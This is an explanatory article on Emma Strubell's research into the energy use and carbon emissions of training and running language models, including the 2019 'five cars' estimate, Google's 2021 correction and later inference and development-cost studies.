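# Emma Strubell on the energy and environmental costs of deep learning

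## The 2019 paper and how it estimated emissions

Emma Strubell (they/them) is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Outside that field, people know them mostly for a short 2019 conference paper that estimated the electricity use and carbon emissions of language models, which NLP researchers rarely reported at the time. Strubell published it the year they finished their doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They wrote it with Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, who were also at the university, and had done their doctoral work with McCallum. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Emma Strubell* lists later research posts at Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, before their current one in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute.

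A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer queries. Both usually happen on GPUs, which are chips that run neural networks quickly, or on TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. Engineers measure the energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1,000-watt device uses one kWh in an hour.

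A data centre also uses energy for cooling and other overhead. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.58 means that overhead adds 58% to the equipment's energy use. The last step is to multiply the total energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity, the emissions per kWh, which is high on a coal-fired grid and low on a hydroelectric one. Emissions here are in CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted.

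### From watts to pounds

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted these quantities for four models whose code was free online: the Transformer, a translation model; BERT and GPT-2, language models that build on the Transformer's design; and ELMo, a language model of an older type. Training them all in full would have taken far more hardware than the authors were using. So they ran each model with its default settings for at most a day, on a single Nvidia Titan X GPU (three smaller cards for ELMo), and repeatedly queried the chip makers' monitoring tools for the power draw. Training repeats much the same operation on batch after batch of data, so a day's average is a fair guide to the rest of the run. For the length of the full run, and the number of chips, they relied on what the models' developers had reported. The energy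 is then

$$\text{kWh} = \frac{1.58 \times t \times (p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

where $t$ is the training time in hours, $p_c$ the average draw of the ordinary processors in watts, $p_r$ that of the memory, $p_g$ that of one GPU and $g$ the number of GPUs. The 1.58 is the average PUE of the world's data centres in 2018, from an industry survey. To get emissions, the authors multiplied by 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, the US Environmental Protection Agency's average for American electricity.

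Take the large version of the Transformer, with 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs, and Strubell and colleagues put the power draw of such a machine at 1,515 watts. That makes 127 kWh at the machine, 201 kWh with the overhead, and 192 pounds of CO2e, or about 87 kilograms. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Model | Hardware | Power (W) | Hours | kWh, with overhead | CO2e (lb) |
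|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | 8 P100 | 1,416 | 12 | 27 | 26 |
| Transformer, large | 8 P100 | 1,515 | 84 | 201 | 192 |
| ELMo | 3 GTX 1080 | 518 | 336 | 275 | 262 |
| BERT, base size | 64 V100 | 12,042 | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 | 1,515 | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 |

For comparison, the paper puts emissions from one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco at 1,984 pounds, an average American's yearly emissions at 36,156, and an average car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000. BERT's total is therefore roughly three quarters of the flight's, and the totals above it in the table are much lower.

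The power readings behind these ordinary training figures came from a Titan X, but the table lists the P100s and V100s of the original runs, so one chip evidently stood in for another. A group from Google and Berkeley later measured the large Transformer on P100s. Their paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), reports 296 watts per GPU, compared with 189 in the 2019 paper. The higher figure covers everything in the rack, including fans, network equipment and power supplies. With almost the same PUE, the run came to 316 kWh instead of 201, so the 2019 estimate for this model was too low by about a third.

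The carbon intensity is less reliable. Strubell and colleagues justified using a US average by pointing to Amazon, the largest cloud provider. A 2017 Greenpeace report put Amazon's electricity at 17% renewable, the same share as the country's, and Google's at 56%. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) cited newer reports that put Amazon at 50% renewable, and they halved the factor to 0.477 pounds per kWh. This lowered every emissions figure, including those for the large Transformer (to 96 pounds), BERT (to 719) and the architecture search (to 313,078). Halving the factor reduced it slightly too much, because the old factor already included 17% renewable power. If the other half of Amazon's supply had the usual American mix of gas, coal and nuclear, as they assumed, the factor should be about 0.57.

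They kept the PUE at 1.58 because GPUs give off up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers, although many cloud companies reported less than 1.2. This reason is not very convincing, because the wattage already includes the extra power a hotter chip draws, and the PUE rises only if cooling takes a larger share of the total.

The 2019 paper argues that energy use matters even when renewable power is an option. Many places have no carbon-neutral supply, and where renewable power exists it is limited, so the energy spent on a neural network might do more good heating a family's home.

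### The architecture search

The last row of the table, which became famous, covers neural architecture search, an automated search that trains many candidate designs to find a better model. Researchers do it once and can then reuse the winning design. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes such a search, run at Google and starting from the Transformer itself. The search program kept a population of designs and repeatedly drew a random group from it. It took the best of the group as a parent, randomly altered some of its features, trained the resulting "child" and scored it on English-to-German translation. The child then replaced a weak member of the population. To save computing, the program stopped training any child that scored below a moving threshold, and more than 13,000 of the 15,000 children failed to pass the first one. The whole search took 979 million training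 steps, each a single update of a model's parameters.

Strubell and colleagues knew the search took 979 million steps but had no record of the energy it used, so they converted steps to hours. The large Transformer had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s. The search therefore equaled about 3,263 such trainings, which would take an eight-GPU machine 274,120 hours, or 31 years. At 1,515 watts, with the usual overhead and carbon intensity, that would emit 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 metric tons), about the lifetime emissions of five cars. The summary table on the paper's first page lists this figure under "Training one model (GPU)", one line below the Transformer's 192 pounds.

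Strubell and colleagues objected that the search had achieved too little for the computing it used. They estimated that it raised the best score on the translation task by 0.1 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, for at least $150,000 of rented computing.

But the emissions row is for GPUs, and Google ran the search on TPUs. The 2019 paper gives no emissions estimate for any TPU because no public figure existed for their power draw. The 84 hours are also for the large Transformer, whereas the speed that So and colleagues reported was for the base size, which took ten hours for 300,000 steps on a single TPU. Strubell and colleagues used that speed in a second row for the search, which gives a price but no emissions. That row lists about 32,600 hours on one TPU, at $44,055 to $146,848, while the row with emissions lists 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, at $942,973 to $3.2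 million. Counted per chip, the GPU row has 67 times as many hours, more than a difference in hardware could plausibly explain. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues estimated that the search's real emissions were 88 times lower than the 2019 figure.

### The runs behind one model

The paper's other large number is much better supported, because it comes from the researchers' own records. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (Strubell, Verga and colleagues, 2018) introduced LISA, a model that works out who did what to whom in a sentence. The same model also tags parts of speech, finds the verbs and parses the grammar, jobs for which earlier systems usually needed separate models. The paper won a best-paper award at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. For the 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of every training job the LISA project had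 run.

The project involved 4,789 jobs over 172 days. The shortest crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Many belonged to 123 small grid searches, in which researchers try every combination of a few values for a model's hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) chosen before training. Altogether the jobs used 9,998 days of GPU time, or 27 years, equivalent to nearly 60 GPUs running continuously for six months. The electricity cost about $9,870 at 12 cents per kWh, which implies about 82,000 kWh. At 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, this gives the paper's figure of 78,468 pounds, more than two years of an average American's emissions. Training the finished model once took 120 GPU-hours and emitted 39 pounds.

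Development therefore produced about 2,000 times the emissions of one training run. This ratio is more reliable than either of the estimates behind it, because both use the same carbon intensity and nearly the same power per GPU, so an error in either input cancels out. That leaves the ratio of hours, 239,942 to 120, which comes straight from the logs. The search figure is less certain because it multiplies one team's step count by another team's speed. Any error in the speed changes the result by the same factor, and there is no log to check the speed against.

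The logs don't show how typical LISA is. In their introduction, Strubell and colleagues wrote that research and development multiplies the cost of training "by thousands of times". That fits a small model that one GPU can train in five days. It can hardly be true of a model that occupies a thousand chips for a month, since nobody could afford to repeat that run thousands of times. Patterson and colleagues made this point about large language models, and mentioned a design search at Google that had cost about as much as the final training.

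The 2019 estimates also cover only training, not inference, which may account for most of the energy a commercially deployed model uses. Patterson and colleagues quoted Nvidia's estimate that inference made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, and a similar one from Amazon. (Both companies were selling chips for inference at the time.) The estimates exclude emissions from manufacturing the hardware (embodied emissions) and the water that data centres use for cooling. Strubell and her colleagues had no figure for TPU power, so they could not estimate emissions for GPT-2, the largest of the four models, and gave only a price of $12,902 to $43,008 for a week on 32 TPUs.

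### What the authors asked for

Strubell and colleagues ended with three recommendations, only one of them mainly about energy. They asked researchers who publish a model to report how long it takes to train and how sensitive it is to its hyperparameters. Many published models are meant to be retrained on other people's data, and a model that scores a fraction of a point higher after weeks of tuning may be useless to a group with two GPUs. The information would also reveal a common kind of unfair comparison, in which researchers tune their own model at length and its rival hardly at all. Such reporting would require an agreed measure of sensitivity and a measure of training effort that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations until the model stops improving. Patterson and colleagues supported the call for reporting two years later.

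The second recommendation was fair access to computing for academics. Industry laboratories had built most of the models in the study, and the authors argued that researchers with good ideas but no large cluster have to work on something else, while funding goes to groups that already have it. They proposed a shared, government-funded computing centre and used LISA to estimate the costs. A server with eight GPUs cost about $20,000, so the 58 GPUs that the project kept in use would have cost $145,000 plus electricity. Renting them on demand would have cost up to $350,000. Cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment would have cost $103,000, so renting these would have been cheaper than buying for this one project. The case for a shared centre therefore depends on the authors' point that the hardware continues to serve other projects afterwards.

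Last, they wanted researchers in industry and universities to prioritize efficient algorithms and hardware. Much of their argument here concerns wasteful searches for good model settings. Grid search tries every combination, but methods that sample settings at random, or use earlier results to choose the next trial, usually find good ones with fewer runs. Free software for these methods already existed, but NLP researchers rarely used it, probably, the authors thought, because it didn't work well with the popular programming frameworks. The 123 grid searches behind LISA suggest that the authors had relied on grid search too.

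In their 2020 update, the authors added some evidence that the field's incentives favored accuracy over efficiency. In a sample of 80 papers from four leading AI conferences, far more aimed at accuracy than at efficiency, and at one of the four, only 40 of 1,149 accepted papers had a form of the word "efficient" in the title. The authors also added a fourth recommendation, that researchers find out what kind of power plant supplies their computing. The type of plant varies widely by region, even for customers of the same cloud company, so they urged everyone to look up their own case in a new online calculator and publish the result.

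## The dispute with Google over the estimate, from 2021

The architecture search became the best-known part of the 2019 paper, largely because people mistook it for an ordinary training run. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell coauthored, traces how this happened. One of the 2019 authors tweeted a table that included the "five cars" estimate, many people shared it, and the press picked it up. Strubell's group had written for NLP researchers, who would know the difference, unlike most newspaper readers.

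The headline in MIT Technology Review (2019) was about "training a single AI model". Some way down, the article explained that the high estimate came from a search, and that without that search the model with the highest emissions was BERT, at hundreds of times less. Other outlets kept only the headline version. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave 284 tonnes as the footprint of "training a single AI". In December 2020 an AI researcher repeated the claim in The Conversation's *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn*.

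The first table in the 2019 paper encouraged this by listing the search under "Training one model", as if it were an optional extra, and giving a car's lifetime emissions for comparison. People then applied the "five cars" slogan to AI of every kind. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described the results in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, a podcast interview with her and Strubell by Bender and Hanna (2023). She said that people who used small statistical models to detect deforestation, which can run on a laptop, were told their work was as bad as five cars.

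The figure also came up in a much bigger dispute. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company had forced her out after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. He also told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including recent work on making such models more efficient. A reporter obtained a draft, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* repeated the 284-tonne figure, adding that such numbers were minimums, "the cost of training a model one time through". That is right for BERT but not for the search that produced the 284 tonnes, which nobody needs to repeat for each new model.

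In the published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that Strubell's group had "trained" a large Transformer with architecture search and estimated the emissions at 284 tonnes, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The group had never run the search, and had only estimated its emissions from Google's description. Bender and Gebru were arguing against ever larger models, and wrote that the damage from climate change falls first on people such as the residents of the Maldives, who get little from language models built for English. The search was a poor example for this argument, because it found a design that needs less computing for the same accuracy.

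### Where the factor of 88 came from

The correction came in April 2021. Patterson and colleagues included Dean and all three authors of the paper on the search, so they knew what Google had actually run. They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about the same as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. Their appendices give the factors one by one, and multiplying them through shows how much each contributed:

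| Change to the 2019 assumptions | Estimate falls by a factor of | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2019 estimate) | – | 284 |
| Base-size Transformer, not the large one | 2.3 | 122 |
| Batches one eighth the size | 8 | 15.2 |
| Google's TPUs, not P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Carbon intensity at Google's Georgia site, not the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The first two changes concern how the search worked. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. Each step used the base-size model and processed an eighth as much text as a full-size step, so it fitted on one chip. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that each step cost as much as one for the large Transformer on eight GPUs, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high.

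The rest, a factor of about 5, comes from Google's hardware and data centre. It's debatable whether to call this part an error, since the 2019 paper was explicitly about GPUs in an average American data centre. For that hypothetical case, the corrected estimate is 15.2 tonnes, or about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions. This is probably still too low, because Patterson's team kept the 2019 figure of 189 watts per GPU for this step, although their own readings for the same chip averaged 271. Using their readings would give about 22 tonnes. The overall factor of 88 would stay the same, because it compares the 2019 estimate with what Google's own chips used.

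They also objected to how others had used the number. Engineers might run long simulations on a supercomputer to design a better LED bulb, they wrote, but nobody would add the whole cost of those simulations to every bulb sold. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, noted that more than 1,000 papers cited the 2019 study for the emissions of machine learning, and that some had confused the search with training the model it produced, the Evolved Transformer. Training the medium-sized version of that model took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 1/120,000 of the 284 tonnes estimated for the search.

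The search may also have paid for itself. Google used the new design in Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96 tonnes, and Patterson and colleagues estimated that the ordinary Transformer design would have added another 48.5. That is 15 times what the search emitted. The estimate looks generous, as it implies that the ordinary design needs half as much energy again, whereas in their translation tests on TPUs it needed only a third more. At the lower rate the saving would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the cost of the search. (Had the search really emitted 284 tonnes, Google would have needed about six Meenas to break even.)

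The correction spread less widely than the original claim. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey by Luccioni and Alex Hernandez-Garcia, still gave 284 tonnes for training and fine-tuning a Transformer with architecture search. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues went through 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine repeated the claim about five cars.

### Strubell's reply

Strubell answered in a Twitter thread after the 2022 paper came out. They wrote that their estimates had been "completely reasonable given the information we had available". They conceded that Google's were "technically more correct", but said this was primarily because Google's researchers could use private company data, such as the carbon intensity of the data centres where the work ran.

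The table above does not support this. The larger factor, 18.7, comes from the model size and batch size, both of which So and colleagues had published. Carbon intensity, Strubell's own example, made almost no difference, since the Georgia site's electricity emitted 0.431 kilograms per kWh and the American average in the 2019 paper works out at 0.433.

The 2019 paper even contains nearly all of what a good estimate would have needed. Its TPU row for the search lists 32,623 hours, and Google's own count was 32,633. Only the power draw of a TPU was missing, so the group left the emissions blank, as Strubell pointed out on Bender and Hanna's podcast. That was a careful decision. But if they had simply borrowed the GPU's 189 watts and kept their other assumptions, they would have arrived at 4.2 tonnes, not far from 3.2. (The TPU actually drew 208 watts.)

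Still, the mistake was easy to make. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the necessary details were "scattered in several subsections" of the paper on the search, and in 2022 they wrote that it described the stand-in task "subtly". They called the faulty estimate "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". That is close to Strubell's own defense, and their arithmetic supports neither. Strubell was a graduate student at the time, and a single energy figure in the paper on the search could have prevented the misreading.

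Strubell also wrote that Dean kept bringing up the old error on Twitter when it was barely relevant, and that he and David Patterson, both far more senior than Strubell, were using their position to protect their own or Google's reputation. Strubell had joined Google part-time in 2020, and said that dealings with the two men after that had contributed to Strubell's decision to leave. This is Strubell's account only, and they said they were not ready to give details publicly. On the podcast, they described early drafts of the Google paper as an "angry takedown" of the 2019 paper and of *Stochastic Parrots*. The podcast was a friendly setting, since one of its hosts, Emily Bender, was a lead author of *Stochastic Parrots*.

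The two sides hardly differ on what should happen next. When Patterson's team asked for feedback on their draft, Strubell told them to report the actual numbers. The team's first recommendation in 2021 was that researchers measure and publish their energy use and emissions, because reconstructing them afterwards is so error-prone. They thanked Strubell for several suggestions, including adding data on five very large models.

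Of the models they examined, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, took the most energy to train. Using figures that OpenAI supplied, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training it took 1,287 megawatt-hours (1,287,000 kWh) and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is nearly ten car lifetimes, for training one model once. So while Patterson and colleagues refuted the "five cars" figure, they also showed that it was already too low for at least one model of the day. GPT-3 would have been a much better example for the argument in *Stochastic Parrots* than the architecture search was.

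Luccioni and colleagues cite higher figures that companies have reported for later models. Google gave about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta gave 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, which is 40 times the 2019 estimate for the search. Each total covers a family of several models. Luccioni and colleagues also liken the old search to the initial training of a large language model, because few organizations can afford either and both produce something that others reuse. The comparison is fair, but it does not make the original estimate accurate.

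### The forecast of a plateau

Patterson and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that the total footprint of training will level off and then shrink within the decade if the whole field adopts four practices, a condition the paper's title leaves out. The practices, with their estimated savings, are using efficient model designs (5 to 10 times less computing), chips built for machine learning (2 to 5 times more work per watt), cloud data centres (1.4 to 2 times less energy) and sites with clean electricity (5 to 10 times lower emissions). They calculated that someone who followed all four in 2021 could match the original Transformer with 747 times lower emissions than in 2017.

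These savings are for a fixed task, and some of them are limited. A developer can move to a clean grid only once, and a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 has little overhead left to cut. Chips and designs can keep improving, but whether they reduce the total depends on how developers use them.

The Google team measured the whole company's energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time machine learning made up 10% to 15% of the total. They took this as a strong sign that machine learning's consumption was "not skyrocketing". But Google's total use rose by about a quarter, from 12.2 terawatt-hours (billion kWh) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so at a constant share machine learning's use would have risen by about a quarter too. The share could also have changed considerably within the 10% to 15% range, and all three weeks fell before the release of ChatGPT.

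Strubell argued on Bender and Hanna's podcast that an error in one estimate for one Google project does not show that training in general is harmless, because Google and others had trained many other very large models. They also thought the forecast of a plateau ignored Jevons' paradox. When something becomes cheaper, people do more of it, and this rebound effect cancels part of the saving. In Jevons' paradox, it cancels all of the saving and total use goes up. Strubell suspected that this was already happening and thought Patterson's team seemed unaware of it. But the team had raised the possibility in a footnote in 2021 and judged it "a better risk than to continue using inefficient models". That may well be good advice, but it doesn't support the forecast of a plateau.

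The most direct test of the forecast so far goes against it. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025, revised 2026), Morand, Névéol and Ligozat estimated the energy use and emissions of training notable AI models, including emissions from making the hardware. They used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which had enough information on 234 of its 897 models. For 131 of these, the developers had published the number of chips and the length of the run. For the other 103, the researchers calculated chip time by dividing the estimated number of arithmetic operations by the chip's speed, which they assumed to be about 27% of its maximum in practice.

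Both rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025. Newer chips did more work per watt, but developers used far more of them. Morand and colleagues also simulated electricity getting cleaner by up to 25% a year from 2019, and found that this did not offset the growth. They estimate about 12,000 tonnes from electricity alone for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or 22 times the figure for GPT-3. Manufacturing the hardware, which the Google forecast left out, adds about 3,300 tonnes.

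The data show no plateau up to 2025, despite large gains in efficiency. The exact slope is less certain, because the amount of computing for many models is an outsider's estimate. These data do not strictly refute the forecast, since the decade isn't over and the field has not adopted all four practices. They also don't prove a rebound effect. Morand and colleagues found that efficiency and model size rose together, as one would expect if savings encouraged bigger models, but the companies might have built bigger models anyway.

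The companies' own reports do not supply the missing information. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's environmental report for 2024, in which the company credited better methods with cutting the energy to train a model by "up to 100 times". Google has also warned that building AI into more of its products may make its emissions harder to reduce, because demand for energy is growing. These statements are compatible, since the first is about training one model and the second is about the company's total emissions.

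Figures for data centres as a whole have the same limitation. Patterson's team had been reassured by a study in *Science*, which found that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Morand and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency's 2025 report, write that energy use no longer grows so much more slowly than computing. That makes the forecast look worse but can't settle the matter, because the totals combine training with inference, and both with ordinary work such as storing files and streaming video. If a billion people start using chatbots, the total will rise even if training emissions are falling, and savings in ordinary computing could hide growth in training.

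A proper test would need each large developer to report its annual electricity use for training separately. Google, at least, could do this, since Patterson and colleagues distinguished training from inference on the company's GPUs and TPUs for its measurements from 2019 to 2021.

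## From single training runs to daily use and whole development, 2022 to 2026

The 2019 estimates used one national average emissions rate for every model's electricity and covered only training. Strubell's later studies, most of them with larger groups, measured what those estimates had left out, starting with the effect of where and when a job runs.

Strubell and nine colleagues wrote *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt et al., 2022). The group obtained marginal carbon intensities for 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud, at five-minute intervals throughout 2020. Marginal intensity measures the emissions from the extra electricity a grid must generate when someone starts a job. Training a small BERT model for 36 hours on eight GPUs took 37.3 kWh, which would emit about 7 kg of carbon dioxide in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. The starting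 time mattered less than the region. In the central US, starting a six-hour job at midnight instead of six in the morning raised emissions by up to 8%.

Users can also wait for cleaner power. When the start could be delayed by up to 24 hours, jobs of under half an hour emitted about 26% less on average. An eight-day job emitted only 0.5% less, because it runs through several days and nights whenever it starts. Pausing the long job when the grid was dirty, so that it took twice as long, cut its emissions by 11% on average and about 25% in the best region. For long jobs these savings are upper limits, because the researchers picked the cleanest hours with hindsight. Pausing would also leave 256 expensive GPUs idle half the time, which few developers would accept.

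### Everyday use

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, made the first systematic comparison of the energy used for inference across different tasks. They tested 88 models on ten tasks, with three datasets for each task. Eighty were task-specific models, chosen from the most downloaded for each task on Hugging Face. The other eight were general-purpose language models, which they tested on three of the tasks. They ran 1,000 queries per dataset through each model, one at a time, and repeated every test ten times.

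Classifying a text, for example as a good or bad film review, took 0.002 kWh per 1,000 queries on average. Generating text took 0.047 kWh and generating images 2.9 kWh, over 1,450 times as much as classifying text. A classifier only chooses among a few labels. A text generator chooses tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time from its entire vocabulary, and an image generator produces every pixel.

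Image models varied widely around the average. The median was 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images, and the worst model used 11.49 kWh, or about half a smartphone charge per image. An earlier version of the paper put that at almost a full charge, because it used a US Environmental Protection Agency figure for phone charging that the agency has since nearly doubled.

The authors thought their most important finding was the extra emissions from using a general-purpose model for a narrow job. Classifying 1,000 texts emitted 0.32 grams of CO2e with a specialist model based on BERT and 4.67 grams with BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose model. For summarizing, the gap was smaller and came mostly from the size of the models. They saw no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation need generative models. However, the general-purpose models were more accurate on average at classifying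 text, and one can replace many specialist models that would each need training.

They also calculated how many queries it takes for inference to use as much energy as training. BLOOMz-7B took about 59,000 kWh to train and fine-tune and used 0.0001 kWh per query, so it would reach that point after about 590 million queries. A service with ten million daily users would reach it in about two months if each user asked one question a day.

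The absolute figures are of little use as a guide to today's chatbots. The text-generation test produced only ten tokens per query, which makes the energy too low. Two other factors push it up, since the readings included idle GPUs in the same machine and the models handled queries one at a time, whereas commercial services process many in a batch. Another study with Strubell, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), showed how much batching matters. The researchers sent 2,400 chat prompts to a model with 7 billion parameters on a single GPU. Each prompt took about 0.15 watt-hours (Wh, thousandths of a kWh) at one request per second, and a twentieth of that when all the requests arrived at once.

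Fernandez, Na and colleagues, again including Strubell, tested such methods more widely in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025). They varied the length of prompts and answers, the batch size (from 1 to 1,024), the software, how the model picks its next token, and the type and number of GPUs. Most tests used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The researchers then grouped records of real requests by length, measured the energy used by a full batch of each length, and added up the energy for all the batches.

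Efficient serving software used 73% less energy than unoptimized code for short chats, 72% less for longer chats and 38% less for code completion. It still used 27% to 64% more than the theoretical minimum, which assumes the chip always runs at its rated speed. A large AI company can't expect to save another 73%, because it will already be using batching and efficient software.

The same study found that speeding up a model can increase its energy use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. This cut energy use by up to 29% with small batches but raised it by 26% with batches of 128. Spreading a job over four GPUs cut waiting time by 61% and raised energy use by 55%. Fernandez and colleagues counted only the GPUs' energy. They also left out answers longer than 512 tokens, so the savings may not carry over to models that reason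 at length.

### What companies report per prompt

Google has published the most detailed company figures, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its authors include Patterson and Dean, Strubell's opponents in the earlier dispute. According to the paper, the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of energy, emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

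The researchers measured power use in the machines that served users. Of the total, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the host computers' processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines held in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. Their figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices.

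Google calculates its median in an unusual way. It averages the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. This figure is a fair guide to an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total, because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The paper does not give the mean or the number of prompts. It reports that the median fell 33-fold in a year, and some of that fall may have come from moving the middle prompt to a smaller model.

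The emissions figure is based on a "market-based" method, which credits Google for the clean power it buys. This method counted its electricity at 94 grams per kWh, compared with 345 for the grids where its data centres are. At the grid rate, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much. Dodge and colleagues had objected to this kind of accounting in 2022, writing that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy".

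Google's figure of five drops covers only the water used for cooling. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher when the water used by power plants is included. By a rough calculation, the rates that Morrison and colleagues used for electricity in Texas and Iowa, 1.29 and 3.10 litres per kWh, would add 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres per query. The total would then be two to four times Google's figure, though still very small.

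Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Elsworth and colleagues mention that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but didn't explain what the figure covered. The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but it comes from a life-cycle assessment, which normally counts much more than cooling.

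In September 2026, Fowler, Almatov and Fein still complained in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* that AI labs "offer little transparency". Outsiders therefore estimate the energy use of closed models from models they can run themselves. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses measurements of open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. By default it assumes electricity from on-site gas generators, with emissions of 640 grams per kWh. That is nearly seven times Google's market-based rate, so two estimates that agree on energy could differ nearly sevenfold on emissions.

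Energy per query also depends heavily on the length of the answer. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* cites estimates by Oviedo and colleagues of 0.31 Wh for a typical 300-token answer and 3.91 Wh for a 5,000-token one, a length that suits models that reason before answering. Coding agents, which work through many steps on their own, can use far more. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported one heavy user's estimate that a day's work with such an agent used as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one run of a dishwasher.

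### The cost of developing a model

The LISA logs in the 2019 paper had shown that experiments can far exceed the final training run, but LISA was tiny. Morrison and colleagues calculated the emissions from a series of language models with up to 13 billion parameters, built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Development emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e, about half as much as the 312 tonnes from final training, and took 41% of the GPU-hours. Manufacturing the hardware added an estimated 22 tonnes, for a total of 493.

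They also recorded power use continuously. Each GPU drew over 600 watts during training but only about 100 whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. Such sudden swings across tens of thousands of GPUs are a problem for the power grid.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for the laboratory's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions. Instruct follows instructions and answers directly, while Think first reasons at length. Both versions of a given size share a base model, and differ in their post-training, the later stages that teach a model how to respond. Altogether the project used 12.3 gigawatt-hours (12.3 million kWh):

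| Part of the project | GPU-hours | CO2e (tonnes) | Water (kilolitres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1,485,329 | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 6,849,712 | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating training data | 4,866,064 | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | – | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 13.2 million | 4,251 | 15,887 |

The researchers measured the GPUs' power and scaled it up to the whole data centre:

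$$\text{data-centre kWh} = \text{GPU kWh} \times 1.74 \times 1.2$$

The 1.74 accounts for the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and the 1.2 is the PUE. For the final runs, this gives 1,947,330 kWh. The local utility, Austin Energy, reports emissions of 0.332 kg per kWh, which puts the total for these runs at about 647 tonnes.

The paper says emissions have grown roughly eightfold since the 2025 study, but that study left out the factor of 1.74. Without the factor, the increase would be about fivefold. The factor is a general estimate from Epoch AI, not a measurement of this data centre. Google's measurements imply that a whole data centre uses 1.72 times as much energy as its AI chips, compared with 2.09 times in this paper, although Google's hardware is different.

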